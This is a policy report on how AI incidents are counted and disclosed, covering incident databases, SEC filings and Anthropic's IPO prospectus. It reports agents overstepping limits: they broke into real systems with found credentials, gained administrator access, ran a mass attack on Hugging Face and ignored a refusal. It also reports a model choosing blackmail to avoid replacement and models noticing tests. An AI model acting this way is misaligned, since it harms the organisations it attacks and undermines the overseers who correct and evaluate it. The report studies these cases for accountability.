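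According to The Decoder, METR has said that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the reviewers had most of the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but they could not run every model involved or search the training data. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's November report on how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is a separate piece of work.

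### Why nobody can rank companies by their incidents

Anthropic has five cases and OpenAI two, but these counts don't show that Anthropic has the worse record, partly because there is no agreed definition of a single incident. Anthropic's July report describes three incidents, which took place in six test runs. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, records all three as one. The Hugging Face attack also counts as one, although some 700 agents took part and it affected several other organisations. In May, OpenAI's agents had used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI mentions this as background and has found no link to the later attack, but another company might have reported it as a separate incident.

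Definitions also differ on whether an incident must involve harm. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a violation of policy. The Medicare case clearly fits, because an agent ignored a refusal. Under a definition that requires harm, a company could argue that looking at aggregate statistics doesn't count.

A count also gives every case the same weight. Marles called the impact of the Medicare case relatively minor, while in the Hugging Face attack the agents gained administrator-level control of part of the company's infrastructure. Without a common scale, each company decides what is serious enough to report. After its wider search, Anthropic said it had found no other cases of "similar or worse severity", so there may be milder ones that it did not count. It is unclear whether the Medicare case would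 have met Anthropic's threshold.

To turn incident counts into rates, a reader would need to know how much each company used its agents. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are one in about 23,500, while its seven runs out of 481 million transcripts are one in about 69 million. The second rate is about 2,900 times lower, though Anthropic's models were no safer in September than in July. It is lower because the larger total includes a great many transcripts in which such incidents were unlikely to happen.

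Wijk and colleagues say only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The share that joined the attack would be 3.5% if there were 20,000 agents and 0.8% if there were 90,000. Even an exact percentage would not be comparable with Anthropic's, because many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks and could recruit each other.

The most damaging problem is that a company that searches harder finds more. Suppose a company has *N* incidents, finds a share *f* of them and publishes a share *d* of those it finds. The number it reports is

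$$R = N \times f \times d.$$

Ranking companies by how few incidents they report can put a company with more incidents first. For example, a hypothetical company that has four incidents, and finds and publishes all of them, would rank below one that has 20, finds four and publishes two.

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and the company found a fourth case only because it was gathering material for METR. A company that has never searched can truthfully say it knows of no incidents, and outsiders can't tell it apart from one that searched and found none.

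### What common forms would fix

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025 so that governments and companies could record the same facts about each event. Longpre and colleagues compared the OECD's form with 11 other reporting systems and found that it collects the most kinds of information. They counted 29 fields, seven of them compulsory. The form accepts reports about any company's AI.

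The OECD defines a hazard as something that could lead to harm and an incident as something that already has. It classes an incident as serious if, for example, someone dies or critical infrastructure fails. If companies used these definitions, readers would at least know what each was counting. The definitions would also cover OpenAI's June alarm, which was a hazard before it was an incident. But the severity scale is too coarse for the 2026 cases. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's cases would probably all fall into the same class, since nobody died and no power grid failed.

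The OECD monitor's entry on Anthropic, dated 1 September, relies on an early account and gives misconfigured test environments as the cause. Anthropic revised that explanation eight days later. A useful record would let a company amend its report and would keep the earlier version visible.

FLARE-AI addresses a different problem. People who find a flaw in an AI system often don't know whom to tell. The 12 existing reporting systems ask for between 7 and 53 pieces of information, and only three accept anonymous reports. Someone who finds a flaw that affects several developers has to fill in a separate form for each. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and built a single form with six required fields. The first few answers determine which further questions appear. The user can then send the machine-readable report to several developers,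 security coordinators and incident databases at once.

This could have helped Hugging Face. On 16 July it knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A single report to every large developer might have prompted OpenAI to check its own tests before the alarm on 19 July. In the Medicare case, a security coordinator would have been a better recipient than a public inbox. But FLARE-AI is mainly for outsiders who find flaws in AI systems already in use. Most of the 2026 cases began inside a developer's own tests, so the first person able to report them worked for the developer.

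Neither form can make a company look for incidents, and neither would give readers an incident rate, because each describes one event at a time. A company could separately state each quarter how many runs it had searched, how it had searched them and what it had left out. Anthropic has done most of this once. If its rivals did the same, readers could tell whether a report of no incidents came from a search of a thousand runs or several hundred million.

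## AI risks in listed companies' annual reports

Companies with shares listed in the United States must tell investors about their material risks, including any from AI. They list these risks in an annual report (Form 10-K for most US companies) and update them in quarterly reports. If something important happens between reports, they may also have to announce it on Form 8-K within four business days. A company that misleads investors in these documents can face a penalty from the SEC or a lawsuit from its shareholders, which is true of few other AI disclosures.

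Companies largely choose what they write about AI. No US rule lists the AI risks a filing must cover, and the SEC has declined to adopt one, relying instead on the general test of financial materiality. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee has asked for more disclosure, including how a company's board oversees AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*.

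### More companies mention AI, few say much

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched over 30,000 annual filings for words such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The researchers read 385 of the matches and found only two that weren't about AI, so the count is reliable. But it includes companies that wrote only one sentence about AI.

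A second series shows faster growth. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025 (cited in Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, *Whose Risks Count?*, 2026).

The 43% and the 72% describe largely the same round of reports. The first series goes by the year a report covers and the second by the year it came out, and companies published most of their reports for 2024 in early 2025. The main difference between the two series is company size. The S&P 500 contains about 500 of the largest listed companies, while the first series covers about 7,000 filings a year, many from small firms. The Conference Board's test is, if anything, stricter than a keyword search, so it can't explain the higher figure.

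Larger companies in the United Kingdom are also more likely to mention AI as a risk. For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports. In 2025, 68.6% of reports from FTSE 100 companies mentioned AI as a risk, compared with 6.4% of reports from companies on AIM, the London market for smaller companies. Across all reports, the share rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

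Jaworski and Sutton also rated how detailed the reports' AI risk disclosures were. A warning that AI "may impact our business" is boilerplate. A warning that AI regulation may affect the company's legal duties is moderate, because it names an area of risk but not how the harm would arise or what the company is doing about it. A substantive disclosure must give both, for example by stating how much the company is spending to bring three named systems into line with a law. Of the 643 reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025, 67 (4.3% of all reports that year) were substantive and most of the others were moderate.

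The 4.3% figure probably understates how many reports say anything substantive. Each report got the rating that most of its passages received, so a report with one substantive passage and two moderate ones counted as moderate. The line between moderate and substantive is also subjective, as Jaworski and Sutton acknowledge.

They offer several explanations for the vagueness. Companies may favour cautious language in annual reports, boards may not yet know enough to be specific, and companies may mention AI mainly to show regulators they are aware of it. Companies may also fear that details will alarm investors or help someone sue. If inexperience were the main cause, the reports should be improving, but the share of reports mentioning AI risk that are substantive has stayed at about 10% since 2023. That figure includes companies writing about AI for the first time, which could mask some improvement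 among the others.

### Did companies warn of the harms that happened?

Allmendinger and colleagues compared companies' warnings with what their AI systems later did. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. Of the 9,001 incidents, 2,230 involved a company that files with the SEC, and 1,901 of those had a suitable filing both before and after the incident.

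The researchers matched incidents to filings by type of risk. They sorted each incident into one of 24 types from the MIT AI Risk Repository, such as privacy violations, toxic content or a system's failure to work reliably. They used the same types to sort the risk-factor passages that mentioned AI. If an incident involved a privacy violation, for example, they checked whether the company's latest filings when the incident began had warned of AI privacy violations, and whether its next filing did. They also counted a company as having disclosed an incident afterwards if it reported the incident on Form 8-K.

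| Outcome | Warned before? | Disclosed after? | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) | Google's Gemini chatbot sends a student a threatening message |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) | Snapchat's chatbot posts an unintelligible image by itself |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) | Meta's advertising systems keep collecting data on under-18s |
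| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) | Google's search changes cut traffic to Turkish news sites |

Disclosure varies greatly with who suffers the harm. In their filings, companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, which include crashes, errors and attacks on AI systems, but for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which include damage to public information, disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power. Companies can face recalls and lawsuits over a faulty product, but no particular person can sue them over a decline in public debate.

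A company that lists many risks will match many incidents by chance. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, and repeated this 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, companies had warned in advance of an average of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data. Chance therefore cannot explain why companies almost never warned of social system harms, though it could account for much of their success with system failures.

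The share of incidents that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026 because incidents of a type that companies disclosed became more common, rising from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70. The number of missed incidents hardly changed, staying between about 25 and 35 a quarter. The share missed did not fall for social system harms, and companies still missed 96% of them from 2024 onwards.

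### Two incidents at Alphabet

Both of the study's main examples come from November 2024 and involve Alphabet, Google's parent company. In one, a graduate student asked Gemini for help with a question about ageing adults, and the chatbot called him a burden on society and told him to die. Alphabet's January 2024 annual report had warned that its AI work "may give rise to risks related to harmful content", inaccuracies, discrimination and cybersecurity, among other risks. The incident counts as covered by this warning because the threatening message was harmful content.

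Alphabet's next annual report, in February 2025, repeated the warning and added "violation of rights of publicity" to the list. It left the wording on harmful content unchanged. Neither report mentioned that Gemini had produced a threatening message.

In the other example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their revenue and press freedom. The researchers classed this as harm to the information ecosystem. Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of AI risk before or after the incident, so it counts as missed.

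The media outlets could have lost most of their online readers without any visible effect on Alphabet's profits, so under financial materiality Alphabet could reasonably leave this out of its annual report. Allmendinger and colleagues say that a missed incident does not show that a company broke the law.

In the Gemini case, two words in a long list were enough for the incident to count as covered. In a sample of 94 covered incidents, the study's main coder found that 46 matched a passage about the same kind of system or use, 43 matched only a general statement, and five did not really match. Tesla accounted for 26 of the 46 specific matches, mostly through warnings about crashes with its driver-assistance system switched on.

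### How much the method matters

Language models did most of the sorting. The main one, Claude Opus 5.5, agreed closely with a human coder, scoring 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 filing passages, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, usually agreed with Opus 5.5, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy because Anthropic makes both models and they may share mistakes.

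The choice of 24 risk types affects the results more. The researchers repeated the comparison twice, once using the repository's seven broader categories and once counting a mention of any AI harm as a match.

| What counts as a match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| One of seven broad categories | 42% | 33% | 58% |
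| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

The 98% therefore depends on a fairly fine classification. With only seven categories, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as covering the damage to Turkish news sites, because both fall under misinformation. That seems too generous, so the 24 types are the better choice. The gap between the two kinds of harm remains at every level of classification, although it is much smaller with broader categories.

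Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings disclosed 50% of incidents, and they argue that this is an upper bound because their matching was lenient. However, they count a passage only if it names AI or an AI system, which pushes the figure down. In 2018 a warehouse robot at Amazon punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The incident counts as undisclosed because Amazon's filings named no AI harm, and a general warning about workplace accidents would not have changed that. The study may therefore have missed warnings that were fair to some investors.

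The incidents come largely from press reports, which over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents. Harms that no journalist noticed are missing, and companies may be even less likely to disclose those.

The study also leaves out private companies, which do not file annual reports with the SEC. One of them, OpenAI, appears in more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Leaving out incidents with no listed company also changes the mix of harms in the sample. Malicious use makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, often because the databases list no company behind the scam or deepfake. The results are a good guide to what a few large listed companies disclose, but not to what AI companies in general disclose.

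### Reports of actual incidents are rare

A warning about a type of harm is much less informative than a report that the harm has occurred. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. After another 23 incidents, they revised a warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved. When a company had already warned of the risk, it usually left the passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that risk.

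Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) reached a similar figure by a different method in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. They took 307 incidents involving 21 listed US companies from the AI Incident Database and searched each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident. The filings identified four of the incidents (1.3%). For three more, the filings described a lawsuit or other legal consequence but not the incident itself.

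Chincholikar and Chawla found no related language for only 22 incidents, or 7%, which seems to contradict the 50% that Allmendinger and colleagues count as missed. The difference comes mainly from what counts as related. Chincholikar and Chawla counted a filing as related if it mentioned either the same class of technology or the same class of harm. If a company's chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, its filing would count if it discussed the risks of chatbots in general, or physical safety. Of the 278 incidents with generic warnings, only 84 had warnings that covered both the technology and the harm.

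The two studies agree that companies rarely report actual incidents, but their findings are not independent, because both draw on the AI Incident Database and the same large companies dominate both samples. Chincholikar and Chawla also relied on keyword searches. To check these, they read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in full and found no disclosures that the searches had missed. With a sample that small, the searches could still have missed disclosures for up to about 7% of incidents. The true disclosure rate could therefore be several times the rate they found and still be low.

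The few incidents that appeared in the filings tended to involve large sums or formal legal proceedings, as one would expect if companies follow the financial test. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million for its driverless-car unit, Cruise. Incidents that caused more severe harm were not detectably more likely to be disclosed, but with only seven disclosed cases, the study could have missed a real difference.

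British reports contain even less about actual harm. Jaworski and Sutton's model flagged nine passages in seven reports as describing harm an AI system had caused, but the researchers confirmed only five, from four reports, when they read them. Their test sample contained no real examples of such passages, so they can't say how many the model missed. They also searched company reports rather than starting from a list of incidents, so they can't tell what share of incidents British companies disclose.

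### What happened with cybersecurity warnings

Warnings can become less informative as they become more common. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research showing that companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. After the SEC issued guidance on such disclosures in 2011, companies began to warn about cybersecurity regardless of their exposure, and the link between warnings and later breaches weakened.

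A made-up example shows why. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies have weak security, and that 15 of those 20 and 5 of the other 80 issue a warning. A company that issues a warning then has a 75% chance of having weak security. If all 100 companies issue the same warning, the chance falls to 20%, which investors already knew. The warnings then don't help investors tell the companies apart, even though every one may be true.

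AI warnings have spread in a similar way, although the SEC expects companies to describe AI risks particular to their own business. It set out this expectation in a 2024 review of disclosures, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. Among the companies that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, the share that disclosed any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Companies started disclosing a type of AI risk 972 times, and only 6% of these came within a year after the same company had an incident of that type. Most of the 972 followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and over a quarter came in the first three months of 2024.

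Some of this may reflect real exposure, since ChatGPT made the same technology available to many companies at once. A bank whose customers face AI-written scams has good reason to add a warning before anyone loses money. But when many companies add similar warnings in one season, investors can't easily tell which face the greatest risk. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also found that 26% of companies discussed AI as a risk but not in the section describing their business. Those companies may face AI risks from competitors or criminals, or may have copied what others wrote.

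On cybersecurity, the SEC later moved from guidance to more specific duties. Since 2023, listed companies have had to report material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K within four business days and describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) says that the rule seems to have worked, but the source it cites is the rule itself, which can't show what happened afterwards. Enforcement has become less certain. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* reports that the SEC dropped a prominent cybersecurity case against the software company SolarWinds.

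### When "could" is misleading

A warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook, now Meta, told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business. The SEC charged that Facebook already knew a developer had misused their data, and in 2019 the company paid $100 million to settle. Allmendinger and colleagues list similar settlements over data breaches with Altaba, formerly Yahoo, and the publisher Pearson.

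Facebook's shareholders also sued, and in 2023 a federal appeals court allowed claims based on the hypothetical wording to proceed. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. Other appeals courts apply a narrower standard, so the same sentence may carry more legal risk in some parts of the country than in others.

Warning that something "could" happen when it already has is not always misleading. Alphabet kept writing that its AI "may" create risks of harmful content after Gemini had threatened the student, but the press had already reported the incident, and one chatbot conversation was unlikely to affect the value of so large a company. A closer parallel to the Facebook case would be a lender that knows its AI model has mispriced thousands of loans, tells nobody, and then warns investors that its models "could" misprice loans.

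Companies can reduce this risk by describing problems that have already happened as well as those that might. Tesla's annual report of February 2021 said that its vehicles had been in accidents that caused death or injury and that it expected more. In January 2026, Meta wrote that its AI work "may introduce" additional risks and vulnerabilities. In April, hackers tricked its AI support assistant into giving them access to Instagram accounts, and Meta's next quarterly report said that its AI work had introduced such vulnerabilities. The new wording is more candid, but it does not mention the hackers, and Meta may have changed it for other reasons.

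The law can also make silence safer than a partial account. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, investors can sue under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule over a half-truth but not over a pure omission, even if the company had a duty to disclose the omitted information. The SEC can still enforce that duty, but a company worried mainly about shareholder lawsuits has some reason to say nothing about a particular incident.

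### Incident reports or a wider test

Strauss and colleagues propose adding an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, modelled on the one for cybersecurity. Companies would have to report AI failures that meaningfully affected their operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. Examples include an outage that interrupts a service and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. They also want a standing section on AI in annual reports, with machine-readable labels so that readers can compare companies.

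Companies use Form 8-K to publish news about AI, but most of it is good news. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 such filings from November 2022 to September 2025 and used a language model to classify the 7,440 with enough text. The model rated 67% as positive and 18% as negative. This shows that investors can't rely on these filings for a balanced picture, though it doesn't show that companies hid failures, since they may sign more contracts than they have accidents.

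A dedicated item would make serious incidents easier to find and might lead companies to disclose them sooner. It would do less to make companies disclose incidents they now leave out. Alphabet could have said that neither the Gemini message nor the lost traffic in Turkey had a meaningful effect on its business. Zillow and Cruise's losses were already disclosed in filings without a new item. The mine-safety rule prevented companies from omitting incidents as immaterial because it had no materiality threshold, but it relied on citations from federal inspectors, and no agency inspects AI systems in that way.

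The item would not apply to private developers either. Strauss and colleagues therefore also want to reverse parts of the 2012 JOBS Act that let companies raise large sums from many investors without reporting publicly. The act lets a company have up to 2,000 shareholders before it has to register, instead of 500, and a fund that pools money from many people counts as one shareholder.

Double materiality would cover harms that a financial trigger leaves out. Alphabet would have to consider what its search changes did to the Turkish outlets as well as to its own revenue. Allmendinger and colleagues think their results support this approach. But European sustainability reports suggest that a wider test doesn't guarantee fuller disclosure, because companies still decide which of their impacts are material. None of the ten European reporting topics deals specifically with AI, and it is not obvious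 which one would cover a newspaper's lost readers. US securities law exists to protect investors, so Congress would probably have to pass a separate law to require double materiality.

For companies in both markets, the Form 8-K item is the more practical remedy for investors because it builds on a form that companies already use and covers a specific event. A duty to report impacts would be more useful to the people affected, if it specified AI harms that companies must consider rather than letting them choose the whole list.

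Allmendinger and colleagues also suggest that public authorities could fine companies for harms to society, which would make those harms financially material under the existing rules. The EU AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses of AI. But fines can lead companies to disclose a harm in their filings only if a law forbids it and an authority can trace it to a company, and a change in search rankings that reduces newspapers' readership may not break any law.

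## Anthropic's share prospectus and the evidence on investors

Private developers don't file annual reports with the SEC, but a company must file a registration statement before selling shares to the public. The main part of that statement is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances and risks. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and published its filing on 26 October, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November.

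The law is stricter about a prospectus than about an annual report. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a false statement of an important fact without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue if the company left out an important fact that the rules required, so omissions carry more legal risk in a prospectus than in an annual report. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care.

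However, no outsider certifies the safety claims. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. SEC staff review drafts and can ask for changes, but they don't test models. The main reason to believe the safety sections is that Anthropic could pay heavily if they were false.

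### Ninety-three pages of risks

Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which went public in June, used 38 pages for its risk factors. Anthropic's section has more than 70,000 words and would take an ordinary reader nearly five hours to read.

The risk section grew during the autumn. Reuters saw a draft in September, and Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info* reports that about 80 of its 261 main pages dealt with risk and roughly 48 with the company and its business. The section's length is a poor measure of its candour, however. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, and many of Anthropic's risk pages cover matters such as competition, costs and regulation.

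Unusually, Anthropic warned in the prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that criminals or hostile states could misuse its models to develop weapons. It wrote that AI models could pass their flaws on to later models they help to build, and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them.

Few listed companies warn investors about harm to society at large, but Anthropic did in its prospectus. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* quotes a warning that AI could "destabilize the geopolitical order". Other passages in the prospectus concern people at risk of suicide, children who get around the minimum age of 18, and physical injuries caused by AI agents.

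Because the test is financial materiality, these harms appear as threats to the business. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports Anthropic's warning that the perception alone that its models are manipulative could bring lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, whether or not anyone was harmed. The filing similarly says that the possibility that its models are sentient could lead to new rules or public pressure.

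Readers disagree about how frank the prospectus is. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic had played the danger down. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary business problem. He rates the danger of advanced AI much higher than most investors do, so he was likely to be disappointed. But he is right that news coverage can focus on a few striking sentences that make up very little of a 70,000-word document.

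### The prospectus beside the safety documents

Anthropic had already written about many of these risks in its system cards, risk reports and incident reports. The table compares those documents with the filing on five subjects. The table's wording for the filing comes from Mint, IBTimes UK, Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

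| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | What it wrote in its safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | AI could lead to new bioweapons | Claude Opus 5.5 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the experts needed for a new one |
| Blackmail | Future models could show "behaviour resembling blackmail" | Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs of one test in 2025 |
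| Models that notice tests | A "significant limitation" on assessing safety (September draft) | One part of an argument that models could not undermine its checks |
| Break-ins during tests | Four models got into real outside systems, working for roughly 10 to 34 hours | Four cases in seven runs, partly caused by biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
| AI speeding up AI research | Anthropic may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration (added 2 November) | No sustained doubling of the pace so far (September) |

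The system card is much more useful than the prospectus on biological weapons. In the card, Anthropic says it thinks its model has crossed one threshold but not the other. The prospectus's warning about new bioweapons is so general that any AI developer could include it.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* describes the test behind the 84% blackmail figure, in which the model read emails suggesting that a newer model would soon replace it. Quartz's *Anthropic's AI model could resort to blackmail* reports, citing the system card, that Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. The 84% is therefore not an estimate of how often Claude blackmails people in ordinary use, and Anthropic had some reason to keep it out of a document for investors in 2026.

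But by using conditional wording, Anthropic presented blackmail as something that advanced future systems might do, when an older model had already done it in a test. This is a milder form of the problem with Facebook's warnings about the misuse of data, because Anthropic had published the test result itself and no real engineer was blackmailed.

A document's purpose can change the impression a fact makes, as Anthropic's passages on models noticing tests show. In the contents of one of its risk reports, "Evaluation awareness and realism" comes under the claim that its models are unable to undermine the assessment of their alignment. Anthropic was defending a conclusion that the risk is low in that report, whereas in the draft prospectus it was listing reasons why things might go wrong. Both passages may be accurate, but someone who read only the risk report could be much less worried than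 someone who read only the prospectus.

The risk report at least contains a judgement, which an investor can dispute more easily than a warning that something could happen. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as "low" in August, and Webull reports that the company thought its arguments would probably still have supported "very low".

Anthropic was most specific about the break-ins. IBTimes UK reports that the filing describes how one model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collect more credentials and change system settings. Anthropic also admitted that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour. Listed companies rarely report actual AI incidents, so this disclosure is much better than usual.

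Even so, the account seems more favorable to the models than Anthropic's latest report. IBTimes UK gives the cause as a configuration error by an outside testing partner, which was Anthropic's explanation in July. By September, the company had also cited the models' reasoning as a cause.

The prospectus's warning about AI research went further than the system cards. Anthropic added it a week after the first public version. The warning doesn't contradict the September card for Opus 5.5, because the card described the present and the warning concerned what might happen soon. But a reader who relied on the card would not have known how soon Anthropic thought this might happen. This matters to investors because, on Mowshowitz's reading, using AI to build better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan. Such progress would help the company beat its rivals, but it could also trigger additional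 rules under the company's own safety policy.

Legal liability probably made Anthropic more specific about known incidents and more general about possible future harms. A company that knows about a break-in takes a serious risk by leaving it out or calling it hypothetical, so it describes the break-in. For harms that haven't happened, a broad warning protects it against more kinds of lawsuit than a narrow one. The filing fits this explanation but can't prove it. According to the National Law Review, companies may also change their disclosures because the SEC staff asked, because the business changed or because managers wanted to.

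### What an investor would still want to know

Hindustan Times reported that the September draft gave no figure for spending on safety research. The closest it came was stating that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work.

This is limited evidence, because the week may not have been typical and salaries are not included. The answer also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work, since making a model follow instructions reliably helps both safety and sales.

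Mint reports that Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that had gone to safety, it would have come to about $540 million. This is a rough upper limit, and the real figure for computing was probably lower, because the total covers more than research, including running Claude for customers. Investors shouldn't have to estimate this themselves, since Anthropic was able to put a figure of $895.4 billion on its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

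Investors would also want to know how likely a very costly incident is. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic incident, so shareholders could bear much of the loss. At the offer price, the company's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. If there were a 1% chance each year of an incident that destroyed the company, the expected loss would be about $11 billion a year, and at 0.01% it would be about $110 million. The insurance warning is true at either probability, so it doesn't help an investor judge which is closer to the real one.

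Human extinction differs from the other harms on the list because no investment would pay off afterwards. Mowshowitz jokes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* raised the question of how lawyers would word such a risk. Whatever the wording, investors who care only about returns have no reason to pay less for the shares, so financial materiality works badly for the largest harm on the list.

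### From filing to listing

The amendments dealt mostly with financial information. On 2 November Anthropic added its third-quarter results and filled in the table of its commitments, which had been blank in the first draft, five confidential amendments and the public filing. On 10 November it set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November and the next day announced a price of $83 a share for 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026).

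Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By the time the offering closed on 20 November, the banks had used their option to buy more shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion at the offer price.

None of this shows whether investors read the safety sections. A first-day rise is the gap between the price the company and its banks set and the price buyers then paid in the market. Both groups had the same prospectus, so the warnings alone can't explain the gap. Investors may have read the warnings and decided the growth was worth the risk, or they may not have read them.

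The published commentary is slightly better evidence of what people looked for, though most of it comes from analysts and journalists. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) asked how far Anthropic would depend on a few suppliers and who would control the company. The missing numbers that the National Law Review listed were all financial. Financial Express' investor guide, *Anthropic IPO* (2026), began with the risks of losing the technical lead, failing to secure enough computing power, relying on chips from Taiwan and spending too much.

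Analysts' valuations ranged widely. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives a fair value of $92 from Morningstar and a two-year target of $155 from Melius Research. These figures don't show whether, or by how much, either firm lowered its valuation for safety risks.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The promise sounds firmer than the filing, which, according to Mowshowitz, made clear that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. It is also hard to enforce, because Amodei didn't say how much confidence would be enough, and American courts often dismiss lawsuits over broad, optimistic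 statements on the grounds that a reasonable investor would not rely on them.

OpenAI has also been preparing an offering. In September, Semafor reported that the law firms Cooley and Wachtell would handle its risk factors. A public prospectus from OpenAI would let readers compare how two developers describe the same dangers under the same legal liability, which they can't do with system cards.

### What a fall in the share price measures

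Researchers usually study investors' reactions to an event by looking at share prices around its date. They estimate how much a company's shares would have moved with the market that day and subtract this from the actual movement. If the shares fall by 3% and the market explains a fall of 1%, the remaining 2 percentage points are the "abnormal" fall, which researchers attribute to the company's own news.

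The news may be an incident or a disclosure, and it is easy to confuse the two. Suppose a company would be worth *V* without an AI accident, and an accident would cost it *L*. If investors think the chance of an accident is *p*, they pay *V* − *pL* for the company. After an accident they pay *V* − *L*. The fall on the day of the accident is therefore

$$(V - pL) - (V - L) = (1 - p)L.$$

Let *V* be 100 and *L* be 10. Investors who think the chance of an accident is 5% pay 99.5, and an accident then costs them 9.5. If the company publishes a convincing warning and investors raise their estimate to 30%, the price drops at once to 97. An accident then lowers it by only 7 more, but the total loss is still 9.5.

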